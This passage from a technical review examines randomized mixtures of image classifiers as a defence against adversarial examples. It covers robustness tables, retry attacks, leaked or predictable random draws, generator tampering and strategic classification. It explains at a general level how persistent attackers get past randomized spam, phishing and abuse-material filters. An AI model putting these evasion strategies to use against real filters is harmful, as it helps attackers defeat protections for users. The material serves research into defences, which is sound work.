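| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 51.82 | 52.13 | 79% |
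| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.04 | 21.11 | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV1 | 23.45 | 25.74 | 25.95 | 27.53 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 24.15 | 26.73 | 25.65 | 26.93 | 93% |

Every mixture in the table beats its single network by 1.5 to 5.4 points. Separate training accounts for more than half of BARRE's gain in all six cases and for about nine tenths in two of them. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, BARRE and separate training differ by only 0.2 points, too little to establish that BARRE is better there.

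BARRE has a clearer advantage on untouched images. The ResNet-20 mixture labels 76.28% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.18% for the single network and 73.90% for separate training. For ResNet-18, the figures are 83.54%, 80.96% and 80.99%.

Some of the measured gain could be an artefact, since ARC may miss damaging changes more often when attacking a mixture than when attacking a single network. Taking the members in random order made ARC stronger by at most 1.5 points, less than half of BARRE's smallest gain on CIFAR-10. A better attack would remove the gain only if it did considerably more damage than that, and only to mixtures. These tests predate the Lattice Climber Attack of 2025 and do not include it.

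The ranking of the mixtures is less certain than their lead over single networks. Under adaptive PGD, separate training does slightly better than BARRE with MobileNetV1 (52.9% against 51.9%) and ResNet-18 (54.5% against 54.1%). Under ARC, BARRE does better in both cases, so anyone who chose between them using adaptive PGD would have picked the mixture that is easier to fool.

### Where BARRE's extra gain comes from

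Each later member of a BARRE mixture is less robust than the first. On CIFAR-10, the five ResNet-20 networks have individual robust accuracies of 41.99%, 41.18%, 39.87%, 39.07% and 37.01%. Separately trained networks all score about 42%. BARRE's mixture can still be more robust than a mixture of those networks because its members are harder to fool together with a single change to the input.

In an equally weighted mixture, the expected matching-penny gap is the mixture's accuracy minus the average accuracy of its members. We can therefore use the scores Dbouk and Shanbhag report for individual networks to estimate how much each kind of training contributes. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

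| Mixture | Members' average | Mixture | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, separate training | 42.1% | 45.8% | 3.7 points |
| ResNet-20, BARRE | 39.8% | 47.4% | 7.5 points |
| ResNet-18, separate training | 48.6% | 51.4% | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-18, BARRE | 46.0% | 52.1% | 6.1 points |

BARRE roughly doubles the gap, but a drop in the members' average robustness offsets most of the increase. Compared with separate training, BARRE widens the gap for ResNet-20 by 3.8 points and lowers the average by 2.3, a net gain of about 1.6 points. Unlike DVERGE, BARRE widens the gap while keeping most of each member's own robustness.

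A mixture can suffer when its members weren't designed to be drawn at random, as with MRBoost. On CIFAR-10, MRBoost's fifth MobileNetV1 network had a robust accuracy of only 33.40%. The best mixture weights were ¼ for each of the first four networks and zero for the fifth, and dropping the fifth raised the mixture's accuracy from 48.05% to 48.91%. A weak member does more harm in a mixture, which sometimes runs it alone, than in a voting ensemble, where its scores only have to improve the total.

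### Comparing a mixture with a voting ensemble

An owner with enough compute to run every member on each image could use a voting ensemble instead. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE's mixtures with MRBoost ensembles, which add up their members' scores. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under ARC and the number of arithmetic operations needed to label one image. Each mixture and ensemble has four members.

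| Network | CIFAR-10, vote | CIFAR-10, BARRE | CIFAR-100, vote | CIFAR-100, BARRE | Cost of vote | Cost of BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 46.34 | 46.44 | 21.36 | 21.41 | 324 million | 81 million |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.36 | 49.38 | 26.97 | 27.12 | 1.2 billion | 312 million |
| ResNet-18 | 52.15 | 52.13 | 26.50 | 26.90 | 4.4 billion | 1.1 billion |

BARRE and the voting ensembles score within half a point of each other under attack, and BARRE needs a quarter of the computation. Both have to store all four networks, so BARRE saves no memory. The voting ensembles are more accurate on untouched images, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 to 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

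The comparison slightly favors BARRE because the fourth member adds little to two of the voting ensembles on CIFAR-10. With three members, the ResNet-18 ensemble already scores 52.15% and the MobileNetV1 ensemble 49.39%. Dropping the fourth member from either would reduce BARRE's saving from fourfold to threefold. A three-member BARRE trails the voting ensembles by 0.6 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10.

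The two sides of the table also use different networks, so the comparison mixes the effect of voting with the effect of training. Dbouk and Shanbhag separated these effects for MRBoost by testing the same four ResNet-18 networks both ways. On CIFAR-10, voting gives 52.15% and drawing at random gives 51.82%. On CIFAR-100, voting gives 26.50%, while drawing gives 25.65% with the best weights and 24.04% with equal weights. Voting is therefore slightly more robust when the networks are the same, and the advantage of drawing at random is that it takes less compute.

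### Comparing a mixture with a larger network

An owner with more computing power could also use it to run one larger network. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that this works about as well as a voting ensemble. For example, four voting ResNet-20 networks have a robust accuracy of 46.34% on CIFAR-10, and a single MobileNetV1, which takes slightly less computation to run, has 46.22%.

A mixture does better in this comparison because adding members does not increase the computation needed to label an image. The table compares each of two BARRE mixtures with a single network that needs about four times as much computation. The figures are robust accuracies in percent under ARC.

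| Mixture | Larger single network | CIFAR-10, mixture | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-100, mixture | CIFAR-100, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | 47.35 | 46.22 | 21.11 | 23.45 |
| Five MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 | 49.91 | 48.72 | 27.53 | 24.15 |

The mixture wins three of the four comparisons. But the larger single network is more accurate on untouched images in all four, by 10 points over the ResNet-20 mixture on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 to 2.7 points in the others.

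## How secrecy and repeated attempts change the answer

The comparisons so far assume that the attacker gets one attempt against a newly drawn classifier and doesn't know which one was drawn. An attacker who can retry or predict the draw may succeed more often against a mixture than against the best single classifier in it.

### What a second attempt does

Suppose each attempt on an input succeeds with probability p, and the draws are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

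$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table compares two classifiers, each with an adversarial risk of ½, by the share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds at least once. One is a mixture that errs half the time on every attacked input. The other is deterministic, and always errs on half the inputs and never on the rest.

| Attempts | Mixture | Deterministic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
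| 5 | 97% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% |

Repeating an attack on a deterministic classifier is pointless, because the same input always gets the same label. Deterministic classifiers are therefore the safest against retries among classifiers with equal adversarial risk.

Giving the attacker a second attempt can make a mixture worse than its best single classifier. In the earlier example of two classifiers with risks of 0.50 and 0.54, where 10% of inputs were in a matching-penny configuration, an even mixture had a risk of 0.47. With two attempts, the mixture's risk rises to at least 0.505, so always using the first classifier would be better.

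With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds on every input where any member is vulnerable, so the mixture is no more robust than its weakest member. In the BARRE mixture of five ResNet-20 networks, the fifth network had a robust accuracy of 37.01% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.99% for the first. If each network runs a fifth of the time, an attacker who targets only the fifth would bring the mixture's robust accuracy below that of the first network within 12 attempts per input.

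### The nag factor

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, used this argument against randomized defences in general. They call the problem the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker resubmits the same input, sees only the label, and wants a single misclassification. They focus on situations where attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and one success is worth a lot.

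They tested randomized smoothing, which in practice takes a vote over a random sample of noisy copies of an image. They labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the labels into votes of various sizes. For comparison, they made a deterministic version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. The deterministic version's accuracy stayed level as the number of attempts rose, while the randomized version's fell below it. This happened even with votes of 100 copies, the size used in the original work on randomized smoothing.

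Voting over more noisy copies does slow the attacker down. Suppose there are two classes and a noisy copy of some image gets the right label 60% of the time. If the classifier uses one copy, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is 99%. If it takes a majority vote over 101 copies, that chance is about 2% in one attempt, 19% in ten and 88% in a hundred.

Lucas and colleagues then used PGD to test whether fixing the noise makes a defence easier to attack. Smoothing had about the same robust accuracy with fixed and fresh noise once the vote included five copies. A second defence, built on an energy-based model, also did about equally well with either. But DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic images), scored 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns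 gave 83%, and three patterns were enough to match fresh noise.

They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise, which is a deterministic step. But a loss of 21 points is large, and it reveals a gap in the argument about retries, which depends on the fixed and random versions being equally accurate on the first attempt. They are if the attacker doesn't know the fixed noise, but an attacker who does can tailor the change to it. The owner then has to weigh lower accuracy on the first attempt against protection from later ones. If DiffPure erred on every attacked image with the same 12% probability, four attempts would bring its accuracy from 88% to below 67%.

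Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, and testing a deterministic version of any defence that uses it. One reason is that deterministic classifiers are easier to check, for example by searching small slices of the space around each image on a grid and comparing the results with PGD's. On a deterministic defence called k-Winners-Take-All, their grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found only 63%, a sign that the defence was hiding useful gradients. They acknowledge that fixing the noise has a disadvantage, because randomized smoothing loses its proof of robustness if the attacker knows the noise.

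### Ten attempts at diffusion purification

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) later measured the effect of retries on DiffPure under stronger attacks, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten runs of the defence on each image.

| Images | Average accuracy per run | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| Attacked | 42.54% | 22.66% |

Almost a quarter of the untouched images got a wrong label at least once, so a persistent attacker may not need to alter the image. If DiffPure had erred equally often on every attacked image, almost none would have survived ten runs. But 22.66% survived, so the errors were concentrated on some images. An owner therefore can't judge how dangerous retries are from the average error on one attempt. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of this danger requires testing each image at least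 as many times as the attacker may try.

They also placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network whose robust accuracy was 60.0% on its own. The combination scored 53.65% per run and 35.55% over ten runs, so adding this randomized defense made the network less robust by either measure.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in how earlier attacks computed DiffPure's gradients. When they attacked with correct gradients, only 17.19% of images were classified correctly in all ten runs. A majority vote over ten runs raised robust accuracy to 39.45% but took ten times the computation. The vote is still random, so it reduces the danger from retries without removing it. Kassis and colleagues add that a login system can block someone after ten failures, but that attackers can retry without limit against filters for spam, phishing or child sexual abuse material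 that keep no record of earlier attempts.

### When average error is the right measure

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues replied to Lucas and colleagues that their own work concerns a different quantity, a classifier's expected accuracy, which in practice means its average performance over a long period.

Average error is the right measure when harm adds up over many inputs. If a spammer sends a million advertisements, a mixture that halves the share delivered also halves the damage. When a single error is enough, as when someone tries to log in with another person's face or get one malicious file past a scanner, we should instead measure the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An email filter may need both measures, because it faces both bulk advertising and phishing messages aimed at a single employee.

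### Draws that leak or repeat

If the attacker learns each draw in advance, a mixture is only as robust as its members are on average. For the BARRE mixture of ResNet-20 networks, that average is 39.8%, again below the score of its first network alone.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion defences against an attacker who knows the random noise. It found that these defences rely on randomness to evade attacks and do little to remove the attacker's changes. This finding conflicts with Lucas and colleagues' reading of DiffPure.

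Leaks are possible because software usually computes "random" numbers by a formula from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who knows the generator's current state can predict every later draw. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) showed that tampering with a generator can also mislead an owner about how robust a classifier is. Changing one bit in every 64 that a common generator produces distorted randomized smoothing's robustness estimates by up to 81 times, yet the generator still passed the standard tests from NIST, the US standards agency. Such an attack requires access to the owner's software. A mixture needs only a few random bits per input, so using a cryptographic generator, which is much harder to predict, adds little computation.

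An owner might try to stop retries from helping an attacker by permanently assigning each user one randomly chosen classifier from the mixture. The table compares this with drawing a classifier at random for each attempt, for an even mixture of two classifiers and an attacker who makes n ≥ 2 attempts.

| What the attacker can do | Chance of success, fresh draws | Chance of success, one draw kept |
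|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both with one change | 1 − ½ⁿ | 1 |
| Fool only one of the members | 1 − ½ⁿ | ½ |
| Fool both with one change | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the same draw for each account helps on inputs where one member is safe, but it makes matching-penny inputs more vulnerable, because the attacker can try the change that fools the first member and then the change that fools the second. An attacker who can open new accounts can still get new draws.

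Another option is to compute the draw from the input, so that the same image always goes to the same member. But an attacker can still retry by changing one pixel slightly, which produces a new draw. An attacker who knows the formula can also search privately for a version of the image that goes to a vulnerable member, and succeed on the first attempt. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this private search, but the attacker can still retry with altered images.

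### When failed attempts are risky

Failed attempts can expose an attacker, because a spam or malware filter flags every malicious input it classifies correctly. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), flagged inputs can lead to rate limits, block lists or human review, and a few hundred are plenty to alert a defender. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) describes attacks that get fewer queries flagged by sending a larger number of harmless-looking ones.

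Suppose each failure gets the attacker blocked with probability d, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

If p is ½, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time when d is 0.1, 67% when d is 0.5, and 50% when every failure leads to a block. In the last case the attacker effectively gets only one attempt, so the usual definition of adversarial risk applies.

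Detection also gives a mixture an advantage that adversarial risk doesn't measure. An attacker who knows a deterministic classifier can test attacks privately and submit only inputs that are certain to work, so the owner never sees a failure. Against a mixture, even a fully informed attacker sometimes fails and may get caught. If failure has serious enough consequences, the attacker may not try at all. The penalty in Pinot and colleagues' theorem favours randomization in this way.

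### Attackers who learn from past labels

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier can try to copy it from the labels it gives. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if the owner can learn a deterministic classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently learn a copy that is as accurate as desired, because the attacker can use the owner's learning method with the classifier's labels as training data.

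A mixture of two classifiers is harder to copy. If they disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the first runs with probability p, the best single classifier the attacker can fit differs from the mixture's output at a rate of

$$\Delta\,\min(p,\,1-p).$$

If the two classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs, choosing between them at random with equal probability leaves the attacker's copy with a 5% error rate. Vorobeychik and Li tested this on Enron emails, giving each of two spam classifiers half the features. Randomizing made the copies less accurate, but the benefit shrank as the owner used more training data, because well-trained classifiers usually agree.

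They then worked out the best weights. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one of the two classifiers and finds an input that fools it, which also fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. An even mixture is best whatever the classifiers' accuracy, but it only lowers the attacker's success rate to 1 − Δ/2, or 95% in the example. Against indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with many inputs without choosing them carefully, the owner usually does best by running the more accurate classifier every time.

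Even the 95% figure is optimistic for the owner. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that an attacker who finds an input that fools both classifiers always succeeds. An attacker who can resubmit inputs also learns where the classifiers disagree by seeing which labels change. A single fitted classifier can't represent that disagreement.

### People who change their own data

Randomization can be clearly better in strategic classification, where people change their own data at a cost. For example, suppose half of all loan applicants are qualified. The qualified ones hold a certificate, and the others can get one for 60% of what the loan is worth to them.

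If the bank lends to everyone with a certificate, all the unqualified applicants get one, and half of the bank's decisions are wrong. Lending to everyone or to nobody is just as bad, so no deterministic rule has an error below 0.5. If the bank instead lends to certificate holders with probability 0.6 and never to anyone else, a certificate is no longer worthwhile for unqualified applicants, so they don't get one and the bank rejects them all. Its only errors are the 40% of qualified applicants it turns away, for a total error of 0.2.

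Braverman and Garg (2020) proved in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that randomized rules can be strictly more accurate for this reason. They also describe two obstacles to using them, which are that the law may require identical applicants to get identical decisions and that the bank must be able to commit to its rule. Once only qualified applicants hold certificates, the bank would rather lend to all of them, but if applicants expect this, the unqualified ones will get certificates too.

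Retries can also remove the benefit. If applicants may apply twice with the same certificate, they get the loan with probability 0.84, so a certificate is worth its cost again. Everyone then gets one, and the bank's error returns to ½.

Geary and Gouk's proof that a randomized rule can beat every deterministic rule in a family requires two conditions. The best deterministic rules must make some errors, and two of them must have no best response in common, for instance because they rely on different features. An even mixture of the two then forces people to choose which rule to satisfy or to make both changes. But the proof assumes that people's changes always increase the error. Qualified people may have to change their data to get an approval they deserve, and they may not do so if the approval is too uncertain to be worth it. The mixture can then be less accurate than either rule.

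In this setting, revealing the draw is sometimes better than keeping it secret. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, studied a classifier that learns from a sequence of people chosen by an adversary. If people respond knowing only the probabilities, then in the worst case the learner keeps making more errors per person than the best fixed classifier would, however long the sequence. If the learner reveals the draw before each person responds, the extra errors per person can shrink towards zero. The adversary must choose the next person before the draw, so randomizing protects the learner from the adversary even though each person sees the result.
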